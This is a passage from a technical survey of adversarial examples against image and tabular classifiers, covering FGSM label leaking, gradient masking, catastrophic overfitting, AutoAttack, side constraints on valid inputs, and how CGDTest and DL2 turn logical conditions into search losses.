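Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced half with single-step adversarial versions. They tried both FGSM and a targeted step, which moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability and so never uses the correct label.

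| Step used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was twelve points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its signs, so the pattern it adds depends on that label, and a network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to recognise them. The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also vanished when the attack was iterated, presumably because repeated steps produce less predictable patterns. Kurakin and colleagues advised testers to use the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. The 2014 MNIST network had also leaked labels, but nobody noticed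 because it did so on only 79 of 10,000 test digits.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, having found label leaking even without the correct labels. For some budgets, the gradients at the clean and altered images were slightly negatively correlated, so the step could lower the loss by overshooting, as in the one-feature example. If this account is right, swapping the label removes only part of the problem.

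### Gradient masking

Training on the least-likely-class step protected a network against that single step, but not against repeated steps. The trained network kept 74.5% accuracy against the single step at ε = 8, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When Kurakin and colleagues iterated the step, the trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 1.8%.

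*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the same trained network and found gradient masking, meaning that the gradient near an input no longer pointed reliably towards the errors around it, although the errors were still there. Single-step training allows this because it doesn't distinguish between two ways of lowering the training loss. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend near the training images so that the step no longer leads to an error.

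Their main test changed the attack slightly. The modified attack uses half the perturbation budget for a random sign step, computes the gradient at the resulting point, and uses the other half for an ordinary sign step. It still needs only one gradient for the step. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for ε = 16/256, with all steps aimed at the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After single-step training |
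|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

A random move with half the budget more than doubled the trained network's error rate. It also worked better than a first step along the gradient, so the network's gradient near the image was less useful than a random direction. In the last row, perturbations copied from a different network caused more errors than those computed with full access to the network under attack. This is another warning sign, because it should not happen if the attacked network's gradients are informative.

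The direction of the trained network's gradient had changed. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A flat loss surface was not the cause, because the trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients training cannot distort. For Inception v3, this reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with a random start or several steps succeeded about as often as before.

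### Catastrophic overfitting

After these results, most researchers considered FGSM training ineffective and trained on PGD examples instead, which took several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training by starting the single step from a random point anywhere within the budget. They tested each CIFAR-10 network against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

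| Training examples, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The version with a step of 10/255 trained in 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. Exact verification, which was possible for small MNIST networks, proved that 96.8% of digits were robust at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training with a random start, and 96.7% after PGD training.

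The two zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to around zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone monitoring only FGSM would have missed the collapse.

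They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. The cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 before the collapse to 0.05 after it. In a single-layer network with four filters, one filter was responsible. It had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and setting it to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

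Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied examples. PGD training works equally well if every pixel must change by exactly ±ε (50.64% against 50.48%), so variety isn't essential. A random start makes the final change shorter on average, since the step often partly cancels the random move, and a shorter change stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

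Randomness also does not prevent the collapse permanently. It extended the workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image differs from the gradient at a random nearby point. This prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but training was about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

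### Newer explanations of the collapse

In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have looked for earlier signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss falls after the step, appear before the collapse. The endpoint of the one-feature example, with its loss of 0.2, is abnormal in this sense.

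Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, observed overshoot directly. They ran FGSM with different budgets on a collapsed network that had been trained with ε = 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. Similarly, with the one-feature loss, a quarter of the full step changes the label but three quarters of it does not. The network had adapted to the end of a fixed-length step but not to the points along the way. SORA therefore varies the step length at random for each pixel and adjusts the range of lengths to the measured curvature. It also compares two gradients that training already computes. In one run, their agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

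Other accounts describe what the network has learned or lost. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. In this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger, which is close to the original explanation of label leaking.

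Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, took frequent snapshots of the weights and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back.

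This study also shows that iterated attacks can mislead testers. After the collapse, robust accuracy was as high as 86% under a three-step PGD attack, but the ten-step version broke the network.

### AutoAttack and the current record

PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It combines four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

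- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls;
- the same search with a loss that doesn't change when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant;
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary;
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's scores.

The second attack deals with a simple form of masking. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but can make the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. A sign step then leaves the input unchanged. Square Attack uses no gradient, so it can expose masking that makes the other three attacks fail. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein retested recent defences and found that those reported to improve on standard PGD training were less robust than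 claimed, except where they used additional data.

Plain PGD can fail even when every part of a model is differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking caused simply by placing a small convolutional network in front of the classifier. A constraint-relaxation attack presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 loosens the budget during the search. This can help if the route to a counterexample leads outside the permitted region, though the final input must still lie within the budget to count.

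RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack known to work. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model for a max-norm budget of 8/255, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The runner-up, MeanSparse, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But MeanSparse inserts an extra operation into the network, and a version of PGD that approximates this operation's gradient reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Even a standard set of attacks can therefore overestimate robustness by about two percentage points.

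### What the single step is still good for

FGSM remains a sensible first test, and the tester may need nothing more if it finds a counterexample. If it doesn't, the next step is to try smaller budgets, a random start and then an iterated attack.

Comparing these results also helps check the evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that FGSM should always do worse than stronger attacks, so if it finds errors that a multi-step search misses, masking is a likely cause. Accuracy that rises under attack, or falls as the budget shrinks, is also a reason to suspect masking.

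The single step can be the better choice against a model whose gradients are unavailable. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 65% for FGSM, 78% for BIM and 100% for the iterated least-likely-class attack on the network used to create the images. Of the images that fooled this network, 56% of those from FGSM also fooled a second network with the same design, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the least-likely-class attack. One possible reason is that repeated steps fit the details of the first network too closely. Wiyatno and colleagues report that FGSM images also survived printing and photographing best.

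Single-step training is useful as long as something else prevents collapse. Pan starts with a modified single-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and altered images. After every epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under PGD and, if it has dropped too far, resets the weights to their running average. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method slightly outperformed multi-step training with roughly half the computation. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

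## Conditions the sign step cannot enforce

The methods described so far check only that the model gets a new input wrong and that the change stays within the budget. Repeating the step strengthens the search but adds no further check. Any other condition on the input is a side constraint, and an input that meets all the side constraints of its domain is valid.

### Why the formula has no place for them

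The sign step has a simple formula because the best change to one feature doesn't depend on the others. This remains true when a condition applies to a single feature, such as the legal range of a pixel, an upper limit on age or a fixed date of birth.

The sign step can fail when a condition links features. Suppose three features are parts of a fixed total, so their changes must add up to zero. Let g = (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.1. The sign step raises all three features by 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.16, but their sum is now 0.3 too high. The best change that preserves the total is (0.1, 0, −0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.05. The second feature stays fixed, and the third moves against its gradient entry. All three gradient entries are positive, so their signs alone can't determine this change.

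If a condition is linear, a linear-programming solver can find the best change under the linear approximation. Conditions that involve products, powers or categories are harder to handle, and no single formula covers them. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) lists FGSM's lack of constraints as a main difference from its own method. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary. PGD includes a projection, but only onto the budget.

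### Kinds of side constraint

| Kind | Example of a condition | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Value range | Age lies between 0 and 120 | Age becomes 121 |
| Whole numbers and categories | A borrower rents, has a mortgage or owns outright | 0.9 renting, 0.1 mortgage, 0.1 owning |
| Fixed features | Date of birth stays the same | The birthday moves by a week |
| Relations between features | Total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | All three rise by the same amount |
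| Grammar and meaning | A film review still reads as English and keeps its opinion | "pKorly executed comedy" |
| Spatial transformation | The image changes only by a slight bending or shifting | Speckle across the whole picture |
| Model output | The correct class must rank second | The correct class ranks fifth |

The first four kinds follow the scheme for tabular data in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023). Images mostly need only the range check, which clipping enforces exactly.

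A categorical feature is usually stored as several numbers. In one-hot encoding, a common format, each possible value has its own slot, which holds 1 if that value applies and 0 otherwise, so the slots must change together. The max norm is also a poor measure of these changes. Switching from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes two slots by 1 each, so any budget below 1 forbids every switch, while a budget of 1 allows all of them, however different the categories are.

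Relations can be much more complicated than a sum. In the loan data that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, used, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months must have a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the loan rises to $10,100, the instalment must rise to $335.46, whatever the sign of the instalment's gradient entry. Other relations are logical rules. In network records, for example, certain flags can appear only if the connection uses TCP.

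The requirement that a change preserve meaning is the hardest condition to write down. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of altering the phrase "poorly executed comedy". Swapping a character gives the misspelling in the table, while substituting a near-synonym gives "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful character swaps but only 7.31% of the successful word substitutions. For tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature and breaks no formal rule. But the applicant is now a higher risk, so a model that rejects the loan may be right.

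Spatial conditions replace the max-norm budget with a different measure of closeness. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts, so the rotated image may exceed the budget even though the object looks the same. Nagisetty and colleagues instead use a condition that limits local distortion.

They also set conditions on the model's output. In their "disguised" examples, the model must rank the correct class second, on the grounds that an input the model nearly gets right still resembles the original. FGSM lowers the correct class's score but does not control where that class ranks.

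### One loan record

The following invented model predicts whether a borrower will default. It uses the number of open accounts, the total number of accounts and the borrower's home status. Both counts are divided by 10, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of one account. The model predicts default when this score is positive:

−2 × open + total + 0.3 × rents − 0.1 × mortgage − 0.2 × owns + 0.28.

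The borrower rents and has five accounts, all open. The score is 0.08, and we assume that "default" is the correct label. The sign step must lower the score, so it raises the number of open accounts and reduces the total number of accounts.

| Record | Open | Total | Home status | Valid? | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | (1, 0, 0) | yes | 0.08 | default |
| After the sign step | 6 | 4 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | no | −0.28 | repay |
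| Category reset | 6 | 4 | (1, 0, 0) | no | −0.22 | repay |
| Category reset, nearest valid counts | 5 | 5 | (1, 0, 0) | yes | 0.08 | default |
| Category reset, total raised to match | 6 | 6 | (1, 0, 0) | yes | −0.02 | repay |

After the step, the borrower has six open accounts but only four accounts in total. The home status entries are now fractions that add up to 1.1, so they no longer represent a single category. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 fixes the category, and the prediction stays wrong. But changing the account counts to 5 and 5, the nearest values that satisfy "open accounts ≤ total accounts", restores the original record and undoes the misclassification.

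Rounding can have the same effect. With a budget of 0.04, the sign step gives 5.4 open accounts out of a total of 4.6, and the model predicts repayment. Rounding then changes both counts to 5.

A valid counterexample still exists. If the borrower opens one more account, both counts rise to 6 and the model predicts repayment. The total must move against its gradient entry to get there, as in the fixed-total example. A correction that raises the total to match the open accounts finds this record, but one that moves to the nearest valid point misses it.

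The same problem occurs in real attacks. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on loan and network data, then used a mathematical solver to search for a valid input close to each result. Either the corrected input no longer fooled the model, or the solver found no valid input within the budget. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) rounded numbers and reset categories after targeted attacks, and some of the corrected inputs were no longer classified as the target class.

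In the same study, Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a black-box method that needs only the predicted label, against a network intrusion detector without such corrections. The values encoding a connection's state should have been 0 or 1, but the attack raised them to as high as 247,739. A max-norm budget would keep FGSM's changes far smaller, but a fractional value such as 0.9 would be just as meaningless as a connection state.

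### Four remedies

Testers can add side constraints to a gradient search in four general ways. They can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the input moves further from meeting a condition, so that the gradient also points towards valid inputs. Projection moves an invalid point to the nearest valid one. A mask sets the change to zero for every feature that must stay fixed. Repair overwrites some features with values computed from the rest, for example by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, rate and term.

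Many methods combine these remedies. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) masks each step, clips the result to the budget and then corrects the instalment or the categories. This last correction can push a feature back outside the budget, so the tester should check the size of the change again at the end. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) use a penalty for some conditions and repair for others, and take the gradient only over features that may change. Nishad and colleagues give each condition its own weight and adjust the weights during the search.

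Correcting the input at every step lets the search respond to the conditions, but can also trap it. In early experiments for *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that the valid inputs sometimes formed separate regions, and a search that had to stay valid throughout could not leave the region where it started. They therefore let the attack pass through invalid inputs and projected the result onto the valid ones at the end, which risks undoing the misclassification, as in the loan example.

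### Whether invalid inputs matter

Some robustness tests deliberately ignore side constraints. An unconstrained search can choose any input within the budget, including every valid one, so if a verifier proves that none of them changes the label, the proof covers the valid inputs too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives both security and worst-case robustness as reasons for testing. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that robustness within a norm budget is the foundation for other kinds of robustness.

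The worst-case argument works for proofs but not for attacks. Suppose the loan model gave the two account counts weights of −1 and 1, with the original score still 0.08. The sign step would still change the prediction, but no valid record within the budget could, because the total number of accounts can't fall below the number of open accounts. The sign step would have found a real counterexample for the model as a mathematical function, but it would be irrelevant to the lender because it isn't a valid record.

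Sheatsley and colleagues object that the usual attacks assume an attacker can change features "arbitrarily and independently". A system that checks its inputs can discard impossible records before the model sees them, so those records pose no risk. In their experiments on network and phishing data, up to 82% of PGD's outputs broke rules learned from the data. On this view, the success rate of an unconstrained attack overstates the danger.

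Discarding invalid outputs after the attack can understate a model's vulnerability. On one loan dataset, Zeng and colleagues found that filtering left an average of 3.7 valid successes, compared with 2,832.3 when the attack used a mask and repaired the instalment at every step. A low count after filtering may therefore mean only that the attack searched outside the valid inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) also warns against relying on constraints for protection. Its attacks succeeded about half the time even when they could change only five randomly chosen features.

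For a security test, the conditions must match what an attacker can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls for an explicit and realistic account of the attacker's options, and notes that some attackers can make any change that preserves the content. A norm budget can allow impossible records while ruling out large changes that an attacker could easily make. Unconstrained tests are still common. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, uses five such tests and acknowledges that they may produce invalid combinations, such as packet counts that don't fit the byte counts.

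The other reason to accept invalid inputs is that they are faster to generate. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2022 study, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. The slowest attack altered real malware files and ran them to check that they still worked. The researchers therefore tested whether training on the faster, invalid inputs would protect a model against realistic attacks.

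| Task | Robust accuracy before | After training on invalid inputs | After training on realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Malware detection | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the inputs that took little compute to generate improved robustness as much as the realistic ones, even though none of them satisfied the constraints. For malware, they barely improved robustness, and generating four times as many didn't help. Even inputs that met every written constraint on the malware features failed to improve robustness, because those constraints didn't guarantee that a working file with such features existed.

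The direction of the changes helps explain the difference. In the botnet data, the invalid and realistic changes pointed in almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware, the average was 0.39, and the realistic changes were also far larger. Invalid inputs that take little compute to generate can therefore be useful for training, but a tester needs at least some realistic inputs to check whether they help.

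## Adding conditions to the loss: Constrained Gradient Descent

A penalty is the most flexible of the four remedies, because a tester can write one for any condition whose degree of violation can be measured. Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), which Nagisetty and colleagues published with their tool CGDTest, bases its whole search on penalties. The tester writes the conditions as a logical formula, and the tool converts it into a constraint loss that is zero when every condition holds. Gradient descent then lowers this loss and a classification loss together.

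### Turning a formula into a loss

The simplest condition in CGDTest compares two terms. A term is either a constant or a differentiable function of the model's inputs, inner values or outputs. The tester can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Writing L(A) for the loss of a condition A, the rules are:

| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | a constant ξ > 0 if t equals t′, otherwise 0 |
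| t = t′ | L(t ≤ t′) + L(t′ ≤ t), the absolute difference |
| t < t′ | L(t ≤ t′) + L(t ≠ t′) |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) × L(B) |

"Not" has no loss of its own, so the parser pushes it inward until it reaches a comparison, then reverses the comparison. "Not (open ≤ total and age < 30)" becomes "total < open or 30 ≤ age".

The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula is true. A sum of two non-negative losses is zero only if both are, while a product is zero if either is. Nagisetty and colleagues add that more violations produce a higher value, which holds for sums but not always for products. For example, two alternatives with a loss of 0.1 each give a product of 0.01, and adding a third with the same loss lowers it to 0.001.

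### Two conditions on a loan record

Suppose a valid loan record must have no more open accounts than total accounts, and a term of either 36 or 60 months. The search reaches a record with seven open accounts, five total accounts and a term of 40 months. The first condition contributes max(7 − 5, 0) = 2 to the constraint loss. The term differs from 36 by 4 and from 60 by 20, so the second condition contributes 4 × 20 = 80. The constraint loss is therefore 2 + 80 = 82.

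The term supplies almost all of the loss, even though it is nearly right and the accounts are badly wrong. It also dominates the gradient, with a slope of 16, compared with 1 for open accounts and −1 for total accounts. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, the first step moves the term from 40 to 38.4 but open accounts only from 7 to 6.9. The third step takes the term past 36, and later steps move it back and forth across that value. The gap between the account counts takes ten steps to close. A smaller step size would bring the term closer to 36 but proportionally slow the correction of the accounts.

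This imbalance comes partly from the choice of units. With the term in years, the valid values are 3 and 5, the current value is 3.33, and the term contributes only 0.56. The total is then 2.56, most of it from the accounts, although the record hasn't changed.

A term of 48 months is 12 months from each of the valid terms, 36 and 60. The product of these distances is 12 × 12 = 144, and its slope is zero because the pull towards 36 cancels the pull towards 60. Plain gradient descent would correct the accounts but leave the term at 48. Since 48 is a peak of the loss between the two valid terms, even a tiny change to the term lets the search descend towards one of them. A local minimum is a more serious obstacle because the slope there brings the search back after a small change.

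### The algorithm

CGD takes a model, a label y, a step size α and a formula. In FGSM, y is the correct label. Here it is the label that the tester wants the model to give. The published algorithm works as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a constraint loss.
2. Set x to a random vector of the same size as the model's input.
3. If the model gives x the label y and the constraint loss is zero, return x.
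4. Compute the constraint loss at x, and the classification loss for the label y.
5. Backpropagate each loss to the input, which gives two gradients.
6. Add the two gradients, multiply the sum by α and subtract the result from x.
7. Go back to line 3.

Nagisetty and colleagues describe several additions to this loop in their text. CGDTest starts from a batch of random inputs that already meet the input conditions. It adds a little noise to help the search leave local minima, and it returns "incomplete" if it finds nothing within a time limit.

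They also suggest accepting inputs that mostly satisfy the formula, by stopping when the constraint loss falls below a small bound δ. Equations need some tolerance like this because a search with fixed steps rarely lands on exactly 36. The error that δ allows depends on the constraint. Near 36, the product rule multiplies the error by about 24, the distance to the other alternative, so δ = 0.1 allows an error of only about 0.004 months. The same δ allows the open accounts to exceed the total by 0.1.

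In the project report *CGDTest: A Testing Tool for Deep Neural Network* (2023), Guanting Pan, one of the tool's developers, shows a version that also ends its search when the loss stops changing. Pan calls local minima CGDTest's main limitation and describes two possible remedies. One divides the input range into smaller boxes and searches each separately, but a prototype brought no significant improvement. The other, only a proposal, would use a mixed-integer programming solver whenever the search gets stuck, to look for an input with a lower loss from which gradient descent could continue. Encoding a large network for such a solver may be too slow.

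### When the two losses disagree

Adding the gradients can keep the search from reaching a solution even when one is close. Suppose one feature x must not exceed 1, and the model gives the wanted label only when x is above 0.9, so every value between 0.9 and 1 is a solution. Let the classification loss be ln(1 + exp(−4(x − 0.9))).

Starting from x = 2, the search decreases x because the constraint loss has a slope of 1 and the classification loss is almost flat. As x falls, the slope of the classification loss becomes more negative. At about x = 1.17 it reaches −1, so the two gradients cancel and the search stops outside the valid range. Adding a little noise won't get the search out, since the combined loss rises on both sides of this point.

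Doubling the weight of the constraint loss solves the problem here, because the constraint gradient then stays stronger down to x = 1. Nagisetty and colleagues suggest that separate weights for the two gradients could improve the method, but their published algorithm uses one α for both. The right weights depend on the model and on the units of the conditions, so a tester has to find them by trial and error or adjust them during the search, as Nishad and colleagues do.

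### The misclassification term

For an original input x and a new input x′, CGDTest translates the definition of an adversarial example into

max(‖x − x′‖∞ − ε, 0) + ξ · [same label],

where the bracket is 1 if the model gives both inputs the same label and 0 otherwise. Like the condition on the label in Szegedy and colleagues' search, the bracket has no slope to follow. It helps the program decide when to stop, but all the pressure towards a wrong answer comes from the separate classification loss in line 4 of the algorithm.

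That loss requires a specific target label. If any wrong label will do, the tester must either choose one as the target or negate the loss for the correct label, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which.

The distance term has a similar weakness, because the gradient of the max norm normally affects only the feature that has changed most. If 500 pixels exceed the distance limit, each step pulls back only the one that exceeds it most. Starting from inputs within the limit reduces this problem, but the classification loss can still push many pixels past it at once.

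### How much of FGSM remains

Nagisetty and colleagues present CGD as a combination of the constraint loss with a modified form of FGSM. The methods compare as follows:

| | FGSM | PGD | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a real input | a random point near a real input | a random vector |
| Aim | raise the loss for the correct label | raise the loss for the correct label | lower the loss for a wanted label, plus the constraint loss |
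| Use of the gradient | signs only | usually signs only | full values |
| Number of steps | one | many | many |
| Budget | built into the step | projection | a condition, if the tester writes one |
| Side constraints | none | none | penalties |

CGD keeps little of FGSM beyond the input gradient of a classification loss. It drops the sign function, the single step, the built-in perturbation budget and the real input as a starting point. It is closer to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search, which also added a penalty to a loss computed for a target label. The main difference is that CGD's penalty can express a whole formula.

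Dropping the sign lets features with steep slopes dominate the step. In the loan example, a sign step would move all three features by the same amount, so the steep slope for the loan term wouldn't reduce the change to the accounts. But if the two losses pushed a single feature in opposite directions, a sign step would still follow the loss with the larger gradient, because that gradient determines the sign of the sum.

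Nagisetty and colleagues incorrectly write that PGD projects after gradient descent has finished. Mądry and colleagues project after every step. The important difference is that PGD enforces conditions by projection, while Constrained Gradient Descent adds a penalty to the loss. Projection satisfies a condition exactly, but it is practical only when the nearest point in the allowed set is easy to compute, as it is for a cube. A penalty works for far more conditions but doesn't guarantee that any of them will be met.

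When the search starts from a random point, a success also may not show that the model made an error. Unless the formula ties x to a real input, the search may return a vector that has no correct label.

### The source of the rules

Nagisetty and colleagues trace their translation to probabilistic soft logic, a framework for reasoning about relational data that Kimmig and colleagues described in 2012. The framework gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and combines statements using the Łukasiewicz t-norm. A t-norm is a rule that extends "and" to partial truths, and each t-norm has a matching rule for "or".

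These are not the rules that CGDTest uses. The difference is easiest to see in terms of falsehood, which is 1 minus the degree of truth. If A has falsehood u and B has falsehood v, the two systems give:

| | CGDTest | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | u + v | min(1, u + v) |
| A or B | u × v | max(0, u + v − 1) |

CGDTest's rule for "and" matches the Łukasiewicz rule until the sum of the falsehoods reaches 1, but its rule for "or" is different. If both alternatives have a falsehood of 0.4, CGDTest's loss is 0.16, while the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 and treats the condition as met although neither alternative holds. Implementing CGD from the name of the t-norm alone would therefore produce a worse tool, because its search could stop at an invalid input.

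The rules match those of DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic) line by line. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) introduced the system in *DL2* and proved that its loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. They also explained why they did not adopt probabilistic soft logic. For the condition that two numbers both equal 1, the Łukasiewicz rule gives max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0), which is flat at zero whenever the numbers add up to less than 1. A gradient search starting at (0.2, 0.2) therefore can't move, because the gradient there is zero. DL2's loss at the same point is 0.8 + 0.8, with a slope of −1 for each number. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) likewise lists the Łukasiewicz rules among the fuzzy logics and defines DL2 separately. Nagisetty and colleagues do refer readers to DL2 for details of the translation, and Guanting Pan acknowledges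 that CGDTest uses DL2's idea.

### Searching for inputs with DL2

Fischer and colleagues built DL2 both to train networks and to generate inputs, although Nagisetty and colleagues distinguish it from CGD by saying that DL2 trains networks while CGD generates inputs. In DL2 training, PGD searches for an input that violates a condition, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that input. One such condition required the correct class to have a sufficiently high probability for every perturbation within a budget of 0.3. On MNIST, the share of cases meeting this condition rose from 0% to 99.96%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

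DL2 has a query language, similar to SQL, for generating inputs. A tester can ask for an image that a network labels "truck" and differs from a given photograph of a deer by between 5 and 25 on the 0–255 scale. The tester can also search for inputs that two networks classify differently, or for an image that leaves a particular neuron inactive.

DL2 also avoids both weaknesses of CGDTest's misclassification formula. It translates "the label is truck" into comparisons that each require the score for "truck" to exceed that of one other class. These comparisons have slopes, so the formula itself guides the search towards the wanted label. DL2 also splits a max-norm limit into one comparison per feature, so every pixel outside the limit receives a gradient. It leaves simple ranges, such as 0 to 255 for each pixel, out of the loss and passes them to its optimiser, L-BFGS-B, which enforces them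 directly.

Fischer and colleagues tested 17 kinds of query on up to five image datasets, with ten queries of each kind per dataset and a two-minute time limit per query. DL2 solved 785 of the 830 queries. On ImageNet, it solved 2 of the 30 queries that set a max-norm limit around a given image and 119 of the other 120. Some of the unsolved queries may have had no solution. But each ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the max-norm limit adds that many comparisons to the loss, and the pattern of failures suggests that these comparisons were the obstacle. PGD enforces the same limit by clipping instead of adding to the loss.

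They also ran into the problem of unequal scales. When a distance and a class score were added together, gradient methods tended to reduce one and neglect the other. For training, they therefore took the conditions that are easy to project onto out of the loss and enforced them with PGD instead. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow et al., 2025) makes a similar division, using boxes for the allowed inputs and a logical loss for everything else. The published CGD algorithm does not divide the conditions this way.

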